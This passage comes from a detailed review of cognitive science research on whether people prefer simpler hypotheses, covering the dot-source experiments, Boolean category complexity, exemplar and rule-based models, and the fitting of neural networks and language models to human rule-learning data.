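Robustness concerns how quickly the fit worsens on either side of the best position. The formula compares h, the rate for the observed dots, with g, the average rate for dots that came from that position. Piasini and colleagues tested robustness with two curves of equal length. One bends around the region where ambiguous dots fall, so many of its positions fit almost equally well. The other bends away from that region, so the fit worsens quickly and the penalty is larger.

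The boundary term is new because Balasubramanian had assumed that the best-fitting parameter setting lies inside the permitted range, but it can also lie at the edge. In the boundary task, a horizontal line and a vertical line have the same length, and the vertical line begins directly above the middle of the horizontal one. When the dots are centred halfway between them, the horizontal line has positions close to the centre of the dots on both sides of its nearest point. The vertical line's nearest point is its lower tip, so it has such positions on only one side. Averaging the fit over each line favours the horizontal one by about 4.5 to 1. With many observations, the boundary penalty grows much as if the hypothesis had an extra parameter.

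The boundary and robustness terms do not measure simplicity in the everyday sense. The upright line is no harder to describe than the level one, and if the dots fell beside it rather than below it, the penalty would largely disappear. In the reviews that the journal eLife published with *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, one reviewer was unsure how these two terms were linked to parsimony. The authors promised a fuller explanation in their reply.

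### How large people's penalties are

The first experiment had 202 participants, in four groups of about 50. Each group saw one pair of shapes for 500 trials, with a score after every 100. Piasini and colleagues estimated how strongly each penalty influenced the choices and divided this by the influence of distance. On the resulting scale, 0 means participants ignored the penalty and 1 means they gave it the ideal weight. In a second experiment, 201 other people saw the same pictures but were asked only which shape was closer to the centre of the dots.

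| Penalty | Shapes | Find the source | Pick the closer shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality | Point and line | 4.66 | 2.29 |
| Boundary | Level and upright lines | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Volume | Short and long lines | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Robustness | Two curves | 2.21 | 2.27 |

In the first experiment, only the boundary penalty was close to ideal. The dimensionality estimate is the least certain, with a standard deviation of 0.96 compared with about 0.1 for the others, but it is still far above 1. The evidence is weakest for the volume penalty, which was probably above zero, although a test the researchers had specified in advance could not rule out a negligible effect.

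These weights multiply logarithms, so their effects are easier to interpret as odds. With ten dots, the formula penalises one extra parameter by a factor of 1.26, which a weight of 4.66 raises to about 3. The formula penalises tripling the length of a line by a factor of 3, which a weight of 0.23 reduces to about 1.3. Participants therefore penalised an extra parameter much more than the formula does, and extra length much less.

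Participants' weights varied widely. In the point-and-line task, participants whose weights were further from 1 tended to be less accurate, with a rank correlation of −.69. The correlation was −.54 for the curves and weak for boundary and volume. Inattention does not seem to be the reason, because people with weights far from 1 made no more mistakes on easy trials. Piasini and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 70% (60% for the curves), so the full range of human weights may be wider.

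The weak effect of volume is surprising because people clearly responded to a wider range in the frog experiment. Blanchard and colleagues increased the range 25-fold, from 4 values to 100, and stated it numerically. The longer line was only three times as long as the shorter one, and participants had to see this for themselves. Nobody has yet tested which of these two differences matters.

### When the penalty does not help

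In the second experiment, the right answer depended only on distance, so penalising flexibility could only cause errors. Yet the weights for boundary, volume and robustness barely changed. The weight for dimensionality roughly halved but was still more than twice the ideal weight for the other task.

Piasini and colleagues suggest that participants were unsure which position on each shape was nearest, and so averaged over several positions without being asked to. The boundary result could also have a cruder explanation: participants may have compared the dots with the middle of each shape, and avoided the upright line because its middle is further away. That shortcut would not explain a preference for the point when the dots lie directly below the middle of the line.

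Neural networks behaved quite differently. Piasini and colleagues trained 50 of them to find the source, using 250,000 examples labelled with the right answers and many variations of the shapes. The networks' weights were close to those of an exact Bayesian observer and varied much less than people's. Networks trained to pick the closer shape had weights near zero.

This shows that networks of one design can learn to apply the penalty or leave it out, depending on which answers the training rewards. It is weak evidence about networks in general, and the abstract refers only to "certain artificial neural networks". Training on that many labelled examples would probably overwhelm any preference the networks started with, so their behaviour afterwards reveals little about which hypotheses a network favours when the data leave the choice open. Research on simplicity bias in deep networks addresses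 that separate question. The comparison with people is also uneven. Participants had only a brief practice session with feedback. During the test they saw just a score after every 100 trials, and their payment did not depend on how well they did. Giving them feedback after every trial of the closer-shape task would show whether their penalty is fixed or whether they had no reason to drop it.

### Averaging, a starting preference or a shortcut

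The eLife editors judged the evidence that people are sensitive to these penalties "convincing", but one reviewer asked whether sensitivity to a penalty amounts to a preference for simpler shapes. The authors answered that a preference means choosing the simpler shape when both are equally far from the dots, and that participants' choices show this directly, without any modelling. The reviewer also noted that the study used only four pairs of shapes. The authors agreed that a wider range would be useful, but said that the boundary and robustness penalties change from trial to trial as the dots move, so the experiment covers more than four cases.

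That variation also helps to identify the mechanism. The boundary and robustness effects are better evidence for averaging than the dimensionality effect, because they depend on where the dots fall, and no preference fixed in advance could reproduce that. A participant who started out favouring points over lines would show a dimensionality effect. Someone who averaged perfectly but had a prior of about 2.3 to 1 for the point would look just like the typical participant in the first experiment. Since every trial had ten dots, the results cannot distinguish this combination from an exaggerated penalty. Varying the number of dots could distinguish them, because the ideal penalty for an extra parameter grows with the number of observations and a prior does not.

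In *Perceptual estimation obeys Occam's razor*, Gershman and Niv (2013) had explained a similar preference with a prior. Their participants estimated how many circles were on a screen without time to count them. The circles had one of two colours, and each colour had its own typical number. For a colour that averaged 65 circles, the mean estimate was 63.86 when the other colour averaged 35, but 62.25 when the other colour averaged 55. If people always ignored colour, the opposite would happen, because 35 would pull the estimates down further than 55. Gershman and Niv concluded that people merged the two colours into one category when their numbers were similar. Two further experiments found the same pattern, with shifts of one to two circles.

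In their model, a trial joins an existing category with probability proportional to the number of trials already in it, and starts a new one with probability proportional to a constant, α. If α is 1 and the first ten trials all belong to one category, the eleventh joins them with probability 10/11. The prior therefore favours few categories. The model also averages over the possible mean and spread of each category, so it includes the Bayesian Occam effect, and the experiments did not separate the two effects. The fitted model still used a median of six categories for a block of 20 trials with two colours, which is simple only compared with a rival model that stored every trial separately.

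Random error is a less likely explanation of the results with dots. In simulations by Piasini and colleagues, making choices more random did not move the boundary at which an observer switched between the shapes. Blurring the dots' positions moved the boundary towards the shape that was a single point, the opposite of what a simplicity preference would do. Only averaging over each shape consistently produced the preference in all four tasks. But a model with a separate weight for each penalty described most participants better than a model with a single setting for how much of each shape a person averages over. Complete averaging would give every penalty a weight close to 1, so it cannot by itself explain the weights of 4.66 and 0.23.

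Piasini and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to whatever is easy to work out. Parameters are easy to count, whereas computing volume generally requires adding up every possibility a hypothesis contains. A second reviewer had the same idea and proposed measuring each penalty's difficulty by the number of examples a network needs to learn it. In their reply, Piasini and colleagues noted that volume in this task is only the logarithm of a line's length, which may not be hard to compute. Difficulty therefore does not easily explain why people neglected volume. People may instead use a rough rule, such as distrusting any shape that leaves the source free to move, which would penalise a line more than a point but a long line hardly more than a short one.

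## Learning categories defined by logical rules

When people choose between a point and a line, the line's flexibility affects the likelihood, so it is hard to tell whether they also favour the point before seeing the data. Logical rules avoid this complication. A rule such as "black and small" determines whether an object belongs to a category, so every rule that fits all the labels gives them a probability of 1, and the likelihoods are equal. If people still learn some of these rules more easily than others, the reason must be their prior or the way they learn. Rules also have an obvious measure of length, the number of times features appear in them.

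### Six ways to divide eight objects

In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins studied objects that were black or white, square or triangular, and small or large. There are eight such objects and 70 ways to put four of them in category A and the rest in category B. Houser (2024) explains in *A boundedly rational model for category learning* that these 70 ways fall into only six structurally different types. For example, "all the black ones" and "all the small ones" are the same type of category, defined by different features.

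| Type | Category A |
|---|---|
| I | Black objects |
| II | Black squares and white triangles |
| III | Black objects except the large triangle, plus the large white square |
| IV | Objects with at least two of the features black, square and small |
| V | Black objects except the large triangle, plus the large white triangle |
| VI | Objects with exactly one or all three of the features black, square and small |

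Participants saw one object at a time, guessed its category and then learned whether they were right. They continued until they had gone through all eight objects four times in a row without a mistake. They made the fewest errors on type I, followed by type II. Types III, IV and V were about equally hard, and type VI was the hardest. Robert Nosofsky and colleagues found the same order in 1994 with 120 participants.

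Memorising eight labels should be equally hard for every type, so people must have used some of the structure. One explanation is that they count relevant features, of which type I has one, type II has two and the others have three. That doesn't explain why type VI is harder than types III to V.

### Feldman's amoebas

*Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) proposed that a category's difficulty depends on its Boolean complexity, which is the number of times features are mentioned in the shortest formula for the category that uses only "and", "or" and "not". For example, "black and square, or black and triangular" means "black", so its complexity is 1. "Black and square, or white and triangular" has no shorter equivalent, so its complexity is 4. Feldman's values for types I to VI were 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which match the order of difficulty.

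Many other measures could also reproduce the order of just six types, so Feldman tested every structurally different category with three or four features and two to four members, 41 types in all. The objects were drawings of amoebas whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. Participants saw all the possible amoebas at once, with the members of a "species" in the top half of the screen and the non-members below. They had 10 to 20 seconds to study them, depending on the size of the smaller of the two groups, and then classified the amoebas one at a time. The study had 215 participants, and each saw only categories with the same number of features and members.

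Accuracy fell as the formulas got longer. People also did better when the smaller group, rather than the larger one, was labelled as the examples. Feldman thinks this second effect explains an old finding that people learn "black and square" more easily than "black or square". Both formulas have length 2, but the first covers one of the four combinations of colour and shape, and the second covers three.

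Together, length and labelling explained half the variance in accuracy (R² = 0.50). Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, in *The acquisition of Boolean concepts*, attribute almost 20% of the variance to labelling, leaving about 30% for length. Within each of the six families of categories, length explained between 37% and 98% of the variance. The highest figures are limited evidence, because two of the families have only three types, and a straight line can easily fit three points well by chance.

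The study's breadth makes it much stronger evidence than the original six types. But participants saw every amoeba with its label, so they had nothing left to infer. The experiment measured how well people take in and remember a category, whereas a simplicity prior concerns which category they would guess when several still fit. The two are connected, because someone who considers short rules first will find them sooner. However, limited memory could produce the same results in someone who does not think simple categories are more probable.

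### Shorter formulas for types III and IV

There is no quick general method for finding the shortest formula, so Feldman used approximate ones. They missed shorter formulas for two of the six types. Let a mean white, b triangular and c large. A prime means "not", letters side by side mean "and", and a plus sign means "or". Feldman's formula for type III was

a′(bc)′ + ab′c

or "black but not a large triangle, or a large white square", which has six letters. The four members are the small black square, the small black triangle, the large black square and the large white square. The first two are all the small black objects, a′c′, and the last two are all the large squares, b′c. Four letters are therefore enough:

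a′c′ + b′c

Feldman's formula for type IV, a′(bc)′ + ab′c′, also had six letters. Its members have at least two of the features black, square and small, so they are either black and one of the other two, or both square and small. That takes five letters:

a′(b′ + c′) + b′c′

Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, used a method based on a standard technique from Boolean algebra to find shorter formulas, and showed that the new lengths no longer predict the order of difficulty. Type II now has the same length as type III, 4, although people are supposed to find type II easier, and types III, IV and V no longer have equal lengths. Lafond, Lacouture and Mineau (2007), in *Complexity minimization in rule-based category learning*, revised the lengths of 148 of the 253 types in Feldman's published catalogue. According to Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, the correct lengths also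 predict the results of the amoeba experiment much less accurately.

Oddly, the wrong lengths predict behaviour better than the right ones. Lafond and his colleagues found that participants in their own experiments did not use the shortest rules either. The participants' rules fit a model called RULEX, in which learners try a simple rule first and then memorise exceptions. Feldman's formulas for types III, IV and V happen to have this form, since each covers all the black objects but one, plus a white one. His approximate method may therefore have resembled the way people search. If so, the experiment suggests that people prefer rules that are easy to find, and Chater and Vitányi's search problem arises even with only eight objects.

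### Adding exclusive-or to the language

The length of a category's shortest description also depends on the choice of "and", "or" and "not" as the basic operations. Computer scientists often add exclusive-or, which means "one or the other, but not both". Type II then becomes "black or triangular, but not both", which uses only two features. Type V becomes "black or a large triangle, but not both", which uses three. Type VI can also be described with three, because joining "black", "square" and "small" with exclusive-or picks out the objects that have an odd number of these features. The shortest descriptions of Types III and IV don't get any shorter.

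| Type | Feldman's length | Corrected length | Length with exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| III | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| IV | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| V | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| VI | 10 | 10 | 3 |

In the richer language, type VI should be as easy as type V and easier than types III and IV, but people find it the hardest of all. Feldman called Boolean complexity "an essentially universal measure", but for formulas of one to ten letters, the choice of operations can reverse the predicted order of difficulty. The choice might matter less for very long formulas. One could exclude exclusive-or because people find it difficult, but then the experimental results would have been used to choose the language and could not also test it.

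People's own descriptions do not settle which language is right. In experiments by Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, participants worked out how three switches controlled a light and then described the rule. Only 2% of the descriptions were the shortest possible using "and", "or" and "not". Many used other ideas, such as two switches being "in the same position" or the number of switches turned to the right. If "the same" is a basic idea, the rule "all on or all off" is very short, but the formula for it using "and", "or" and "not" includes six switch positions.

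One response is to let learners consider many formulas at once instead of only the shortest, as in models that infer rules in a mental language. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) reports the error rates of one such model, Rational Rules, as 0% for type I, 17% for type II, 24% to 25% for types III to V and 48% for type VI. These rates follow the classic order of difficulty, although type II becomes harder than type III at one setting of the model.

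Another response is to give up formula length. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird count the separate possibilities that a learner has to keep in mind after dropping irrelevant features. "Black" is one possibility, and "black square or white triangle" is two. This count explains 57% of the variance in Feldman's data. *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning* (Vigo, 2009) proposes a measure based on how similar a category's members are to one another, which explains about 42%. A later measure of Feldman's explains about 50%. Such small differences on a single dataset are weak grounds for choosing among the theories, especially since the count of possibilities also gives types II and III the same value.

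### The fragile advantage of type II

The advantage of type II is the hardest part of the order for many theories to explain, and it often fails to appear. Kurtz (2005), in *Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning*, taught 109 students type I, II or IV. He used patterned squares with subtler features, such as a smooth or dotted texture, instead of bold shapes. During learning, accuracy was 71% for type II and 72% for type IV. In the type II group, 44% mastered the task, compared with 26% in the type IV group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

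In a second experiment, Kurtz used five features. One group learned a category like type IV, but saw only clear members, which had at least four of the five typical features. A formula of length 4 is enough to separate these objects: "at least one of the first two typical features, and at least one of the next two". The type II rule also has length 4, so Boolean complexity predicts that the two are equally hard to learn, but accuracy was 81% for the clear members and 73% for type II. The comparison slightly favors the first group, which had only half as many objects and saw each of them twice as often.

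Crump, McDonnell and Gureckis repeated the classic experiment online in *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* (2013). They used the original kind of shapes, checked that people understood the instructions, and assigned 50 people to each of four category types. Error rates fell about equally fast for types II and IV, but more people mastered type II (73%) than type IV (56%).

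Instructions may explain much of the disagreement. In 2013, Kurtz and colleagues reported that type II was easier than types III to V only when the instructions encouraged people to look for rules or focus on particular features. People learning type II also tended to split into fast and slow groups, as expected if some discover the rule and others never do. The average difficulty of type II can therefore be misleading, because it depends on how many people in the sample looked for a rule.

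Pape, Kurtz and Sayama (2014) argue in *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* that the classic order is the exception. When the features are hard to separate, such as the hue, brightness and saturation of a colour, the order from easiest to hardest is I, IV, III, V, II, VI. Four rhesus monkeys also found type II harder than types III to V. Another team tested four of the types on children aged 3, 5 and 8, and type II was the hardest.

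Pape and colleagues derive both orders from a measure that involves no logical formulas. They calculate how uncertain the category remains when a learner knows none, one, two or all three of an object's features, and add up the results. For type II, the uncertainty is 1 bit with no features or one. With two features, it is 0 if they are colour and shape and 1 for any other pair. The total is therefore 2 bits for a learner who always uses the best pair, and averages 2.67 for one who uses all pairs equally. For type IV, the total is 2.31 for both learners, so type II is easier for the first learner and harder for the second. Pape and colleagues already knew both orders when they devised this measure.

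### Exemplar models

In an exemplar model, people store the objects they have seen and put a new object in the category whose stored members it resembles most. Mathy, Haladjian and colleagues (2013) work through a simple version in *Similarity-Dissimilarity Competition in Disjunctive Classification Tasks*. The distance between two objects is the number of features in which they differ, and their similarity is e^(−distance). The probability of a correct answer is the object's total similarity to the members of its own category, divided by its total similarity to all eight objects.

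In type II, an object is at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3 from the members of its own category, including itself, and at distances 1, 1, 2 and 2 from the members of the other category. The similarities add up to 1.55 for its own category and 1.01 for the other, so the probability of a correct answer is 1.55 / 2.56, or 0.61.

The distance between two objects depends on how the learner divides attention among their features. Suppose a learner has 3 units of attention, and each feature on which the objects differ adds distance equal to the attention it receives. Someone learning a type II category can ignore size and give 1.5 units each to colour and shape. The table shows the results of the same formula for all six types, first with equal attention and then with the division of attention that gives the most correct answers.

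| Type | Equal attention | Best division of attention |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| II | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| III | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IV | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| V | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| VI | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Equal attention to the three features produces exactly the order that Pape and colleagues consider the general one. Dividing attention optimally makes type II the second easiest, as in the classic order, although types III, IV and V are not quite equally difficult. Type IV doesn't benefit from uneven attention because its three features are equally informative. John Kruschke's ALCOVE model (1992) learns from its errors how to divide attention, and it reproduces the classic order without containing any rules. We therefore can't infer from the order that people have a prior over formulas, although concentrating on a few features is arguably a preference for simplicity too.

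The same calculation can also account for the failures to replicate. If the features are harder to tell apart, so that the learner has only 2 units to divide, type IV is slightly easier than type II even with the best division, by 0.62 to 0.61. With 6 units, type II is well ahead, by 0.91 to 0.84. This flexibility makes it easier for exemplar models to fit the results, so a good fit is weaker evidence for them. Aitkin and Feldman (2006) make a similar criticism in *Subjective Complexity of Categories Defined over Three-Valued Features*, that the effect of complexity in these models depends heavily on the settings.

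Kurtz found more direct evidence against selective attention. After participants learned a category, he asked them to rate how similar pairs of objects looked. People who have learned type II by attending to two features should give those features more weight. Instead, a match on either relevant feature (correlations of .45 and .40) predicted the ratings about as well as a match on the irrelevant one (.42). A match on both relevant features predicted them better (.62). He concluded that learners had recoded the objects in terms of the combination, which is closer to forming a rule than to selective attention.

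The best predictions so far come from combining a Bayesian model with a neural network. Lake and colleagues trained a network to imitate a Bayesian model of the six types, then adjusted it to fit human answers. The adjusted network predicted new answers better than the Bayesian model did, while a network trained only on human answers did worse than both. The Bayesian assumptions were evidently useful, but they missed regularities in people's answers.

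### Features with more than two values

Most real features have more than two values, so a formula built from yes-or-no features cannot describe them directly. Aitkin and Feldman used shapes in three colours and measured complexity by counting statements such as "if it is red, it is not a circle". Fourteen students learned simpler categories more accurately, but complexity explained only 6% of the variance for three-member categories and 11% for four-member categories. These figures cannot be compared with the 50% in the amoeba study, because they include differences between participants, which Feldman had averaged out.

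*Categorization Under Complexity* (Fass and Feldman, 2002) extended the idea to categories that occupy regions of a two-dimensional space. Earlier studies had mostly used a single compact region, but this one also included highly irregular categories. Total description length gave a good account of how well people learned them. The result suggests that complexity also affects the learning of categories not defined by logical formulas, but each extension needs a new code, and success with one code is not evidence for the others.

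People also sort objects into groups when nobody has labelled them. Pothos and Chater (2002), in *A simplicity principle in unsupervised human categorization*, propose that people choose the grouping that gives the shortest description of how similar the objects are. The description consists of comparisons, such as "A and B are closer together than C and D", each of which takes one bit. Five points have ten distances between them, and comparing each distance with every other takes 45 comparisons, or 45 bits.

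A grouping saves bits because it implies that any two points in the same group are closer together than any two in different groups. Suppose three of the points are in one group and two are in another. There are four distances within the groups and six between them, so the grouping determines 4 × 6 = 24 comparisons and leaves 21 to be listed. Identifying this grouping among the 15 ways of dividing five points into two groups takes 3.9 bits, and recording that none of the 24 implied comparisons is wrong takes another 4.6. The total is about 30 bits instead of 45.

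The model doesn't need the number of groups specified in advance, and it predicts that people will agree more when one grouping saves a lot of bits. Pothos and Chater report that four experiments supported their predictions. They used meaningless shapes to exclude background knowledge, which also influences how people form everyday categories. Ten objects allow about 100,000 groupings, so people are unlikely to agree on a few of them by chance.

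However, these experiments provide little evidence about a simplicity prior. In the example, only the 3.9 bits for identifying the grouping correspond to a prior, and every division into two groups requires the same 3.9 bits. The model ranks the natural clusters above other pairs of groups only because they fit the distances better.

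## Rules as short programs in a mental language

Boolean complexity counts every mention of a feature equally and depends only on the shortest formula for a category. Language-of-thought models drop both restrictions. The name comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued in 1975 that people think in an internal language with a stock of basic concepts and rules for combining them. In these models, learning a category means finding an expression in this language, much like a short computer program, that sorts the objects correctly. A grammar determines which expressions are possible and how probable each one is before the learner sees any examples. Longer expressions take more steps to build, and each step lowers their probability, so the grammar itself supplies the simplicity prior.

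### A small grammar worked by hand

Suppose a learner builds rules for Shepard's objects at random. A rule tests for a single feature with probability 1/2, has the form "A and B" with probability 1/4, and has the form "A or B" with probability 1/4, where A and B are rules built in the same way. Each single-feature test checks for black, white, square, triangular, small or large, with probability 1/6 each.

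The rule "black" requires two choices, so its prior is 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12. The rule "black and square" requires choosing "and" and then two single tests, so its prior is 1/4 × 1/12 × 1/12 = 1/576. The learner then sees two black squares that belong to the category and two white squares that don't. Both rules fit all four examples, so the odds remain at the prior's 48 to 1 in favour of "black". As codes, the two rules are 3.6 and 9.2 bits long.

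The next example is a black triangle labelled as not belonging. If labels were always right, this would eliminate "black", but most models allow for errors. Suppose a label follows the true rule 90% of the time and is otherwise a coin toss. A label that agrees with the rule then has probability .95 and one that disagrees has .05, so the black triangle favours the longer rule, "black and square", by 19 to 1. "Black" still leads overall by about 2.5 to 1. After a second black triangle, "black and square" leads by 7.5 to 1. If half of all labels were coin tosses, each triangle would favour the longer rule by only 3 to 1, and that rule would need four triangles to take the lead.

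A rule's prior depends on the probabilities of the steps that generate it as well as their number. In this grammar, "black and square" has the same prior as "black or square". If "and" had probability 0.4 and "or" had 0.1, the first rule would be four times as probable as the second, although they are equally long. Probabilities estimated from people's answers will describe their prior, but they may reflect much more than a preference for short rules.

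### The Rational Rules model

In 2008, Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues presented the Rational Rules model in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*. The model avoids choosing the weights by averaging over all possible step probabilities. As a result, a step becomes more probable once a rule has used it. For example, a rule that tests the same feature twice has 2.7 times the prior of an otherwise similar rule that tests four different features. The model can therefore concentrate on a few features without separate settings for attention. Each example that a rule gets wrong divides the rule's probability by e^b, where b is the only setting the researchers adjusted to fit average answers.

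Their first test used a well-known category devised by Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer in 1978. People learn to sort nine objects with four yes-or-no features into groups A and B, then classify seven new objects. A rule that tests one feature sorts seven of the nine correctly. A rule that tests all four sorts all nine correctly, but its prior is tens of thousands of times lower. When b is 1, each mistake divides a rule's probability by only 2.7, so the one-feature rules are more probable. When b is 6, each mistake divides it by about 400, and the four-feature rule is more probable, at .059 against .027.

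Definite rules can produce graded answers because even the leading rule has only a small share of the probability. One new object had all the typical features of group A. People put it in A 82% of the time, more often than most of the A objects they had studied. The model gives 95%, because its leading rules all agree about this object and disagree about others. Each person may hold just one rule, but if different people hold different rules, their average answers will still look like judgments of similarity to a typical member.

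The model explained 98% of the variance in these answers, the same as RULEX and slightly more than a similarity-based model (96%). Its advantage is that it has fewer adjustable settings, since RULEX has up to nine and the similarity model at least four. The data provide little evidence about whether people use rules or remembered examples, but they show that a simplicity prior with no fitted weights can fit these answers as well as much more flexible models.

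In this model, seeing the same examples N times has the same effect as multiplying b by N, so with practice learners should move from simple, imperfect rules to longer, more accurate ones. In a 1993 experiment by Stephen McKinley and Robert Nosofsky, people did rely on single features at first and on a combination of two features later. The model explained 69% of the variance after the first round of training, with b at 1, and 95% at the end, with b at 7. It did less well with continuous features (82%), where its predictions also depend on which dimensions count as basic.

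### What makes an object "wudsy"

Most classic experiments use rules about one object at a time. In *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) taught 108 rules to 1,596 people online, including many that depend on the other objects in view, such as "the largest blue object". Participants had to work out what "wudsy", a word in an alien language, meant. For each set of one to five shapes, they decided which were wudsy and then saw the correct answers, which stayed on the screen. Each person saw 25 sets for a rule, or about 75 objects, and got 78% right on average, compared with 56% for guessing.

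This design is closer to inductive inference than the amoeba experiment, because people had to answer while several rules still fitted. It also records which mistakes they made. A learner who has settled on "circle" when the rule is "circle and not blue" will misclassify exactly the blue circles. Individuals often made errors for a while and then answered almost perfectly, as if they had suddenly found the rule.

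Piantadosi and colleagues built models that differed in their basic operations. Each rule had two lists of examples, and the researchers fitted the models to people's answers on one list and tested them on the other. The table shows some of the results for rules that concern only an object's own features.

| Model | Fitted settings | Variance explained on new lists |
|---|---|---|
| "And", "or", "not", "implies", "if and only if" | 27 | 88% |
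| "And", "or", "not" | 25 | 87% |
| "Not both" only | 24 | 84% |
| Same operations as the first model, flat prior | 4 | 77% |
| Exemplars | 5 | 55% |
| Single features only | 19 | 54% |

The "not both" model can express every rule that the first model can, but needs three operations for "A or B". Its poorer score is therefore evidence about which rules are short for people, not about which rules they can understand. The finer differences are less certain, because statistical tests could not distinguish the first model from the second, or from models that required rules to have a standard form. The exemplar result is also weak evidence against exemplar theories in general, since these theories deal with single objects and the researchers had to invent a way to compare whole sets.

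"If and only if" is true when both parts are true or both are false, so it is the opposite of exclusive-or. With exclusive-or added, Boolean complexity predicts that type VI is much easier to learn than it is, because every operation counts equally. A weighted grammar can include such an operation with a larger complexity penalty, instead of leaving it out or counting it like any other. However, that penalty is another number to estimate.

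For the full set of 108 rules, the researchers compared 21 models. The best one added "there exists", "for all" and "there is at most one" to the logical operations, and explained 66% of the variance, compared with 58% without these additions. Adding operations that range over properties, as in "there is a colour that all the objects share", always made a model's predictions worse. People can understand such statements, but they don't seem to try them early when guessing what a new word means.

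### How much of the fit comes from simplicity?

The most direct comparison available is with the flat-prior model, which has the same operations as the best model but treats long and short rules as equally probable. It explains 77% of the variance in individual answers, compared with 88% for the best model, but only 6% of the variance in the average difficulty of each rule, compared with 60%. The flat-prior model can often predict how people will label a particular object, because any rule that fits the evidence gets many objects right, but it can barely predict which rules people will find hard. The comparison may understate the effect of simplicity, because the models could consider only finite lists of rules, and the researchers compiled those lists with a search that favours short ones.

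However, the best model also has 23 more fitted parameters than the flat one, most of them weights for particular operations and features. Piantadosi and colleagues did not report a version with a simplicity prior and equal weights, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of the simplicity prior from that of the fitted weights. Some of the weights seem doubtful as measures of a human prior. The fitted grammar makes "circle" about twice as probable as the other shapes, and "blue" more probable than the other colours. But the researchers shuffled the shapes and colours across participants, so a preference for circles or blue can hardly be the reason. In their standard form, the rules taught in the experiment mention blue and circles far more often than anything else, and the weights probably reflect some of that imbalance. Testing on new lists would not reveal the problem, because the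 new lists use the same rules.

Another setting controls the strength of the whole prior, and its fitted value usually weakened the prior. A value of 2, for example, would reduce odds of 48 to 1 to about 7 to 1. A further setting gives the share of labels that follow the rule. Its fitted value was slightly below half, so the model matches people only if it treats about half the labels as random, although every label in the experiment was correct.

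Newer work by Lake and colleagues partly fills the gap. They started from the best of the 21 grammars but made nearly all its steps equally probable and removed the noise. They then trained a neural network to imitate the resulting Bayesian model, as they had done for the six types of category. Only one setting, for random lapses, depended on the human data. The network still predicted people's answers on the new lists better than the fitted original, with a log-likelihood of −77,250 compared with −79,023 (closer to zero is better). Predictions this good evidently don't require fitted weights. This isn't a clean test, because the network differs from the original in several ways at once and no matching network was trained on a flat prior.

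### Networks that predict people better

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) used the same data to test how much the symbolic models miss. They described the objects in words to large language models and adjusted about 2% of the weights of one, Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma, to reproduce human answers on the training lists. On the other lists, it explained 84.8% of the variance in people's answers, compared with 66% for the best symbolic model. A copy trained on the correct labels was about 93% accurate but explained only 57.6% of the variance. The first network's advantage therefore comes largely from predicting people's mistakes.

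When Loo and colleagues left 20 rules out of the training, the adjusted network's fit on those rules was not significantly worse, so it had not simply memorised how people respond to each rule. But it did hardly better than the original network on two further rules, about the majority and minority colour in a set, which used ideas that none of the training rules contained.

Lake and colleagues then trained their network on human answers as well. Its log-likelihood on the new lists rose to −69,424, higher than all 21 Bayesian models. A network of the same design trained only on human answers, without first imitating the grammar, scored −106,926. The combined network's performance also improved on rules absent from its human training data.

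With about 20 people per list and 75 answers each, the 108 rules give roughly 160,000 answers. The network's gain of 9,600 over the best Bayesian model therefore means that it gave people's actual answers about 6% more probability on average. By the same rough count, replacing a flat prior with the best fitted grammar also raised the probability by about 6% per answer for the simpler rules. The symbolic model's shortfall is therefore about as large as its prior's contribution, although the two figures come from different sets of rules.

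The networks predicted some of the answers on new lists that the symbolic model missed, so at least 19 percentage points of the variance it left unexplained must be systematic rather than noise. A better choice of basic operations might explain some of this variance. Some may have little to do with the prior and instead reflect the order in which people try out rules, or an assumption that a word like "wudsy" describes an object and not its neighbours. When the true rule was "the largest blue object", fewer people chose the blue objects in very small sets, perhaps because they were unsure whether "largest" applied. The networks predict such habits without explaining them, and nobody can read a measure of simplicity directly from their millions of weights.

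The two teams draw nearly opposite conclusions about simplicity. Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to state the rule it was using. The model classified objects about as well as people on the simpler rules, but the rules it stated were often longer than necessary. For "blue or green" it gave "green, or a blue triangle or rectangle". Its final rule was equivalent to the true one in 44% of cases, compared with 82% for the symbolic model. Loo and colleagues suggest that people may also lack a strong preference for short rules and may instead add pieces to a rule to cover each new example.

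That is possible, but the evidence is thin because it comes from GPT-4, whereas the close match with human answers comes from Gemma. The original participants wrote down what they thought "wudsy" meant, but Piantadosi and colleagues found the descriptions too ambiguous to analyse. For example, many people wrote "tallest" without saying whether ties counted.

Lake and colleagues found that their network shifted towards simpler rules after it learned from human answers. The rules that best described its answers had on average 2.2 fewer operations and tests, and single features gained influence. The number game showed the same tendency. After the examples 66 and 78, the standard Bayesian model gives "multiples of 6" a probability of .53 and "even numbers" only .05. The tuned network's answers correspond to a weight of .46 on even numbers, which is closer to what people say. Because this analysis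 describes the answers only with rules from the original grammar, it might overlook long rules that people had patched together.

The shift also seems to contradict the 2016 fit, which weakened the prior, probably because the two models treat evidence differently. The 2016 model discounts half of the labels, so its learners would keep simple rules for too long unless the prior were weaker. The newer network starts with no noise, so a single counterexample eliminates a simple rule, and it has to learn from people to abandon such rules more slowly. A strong prior with reliable evidence can produce almost the same answers as a weak prior with doubtful evidence. Estimates of how strongly people prefer simple rules therefore depend on how much a model assumes they learn from each example.

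### Compressing sequences in memory

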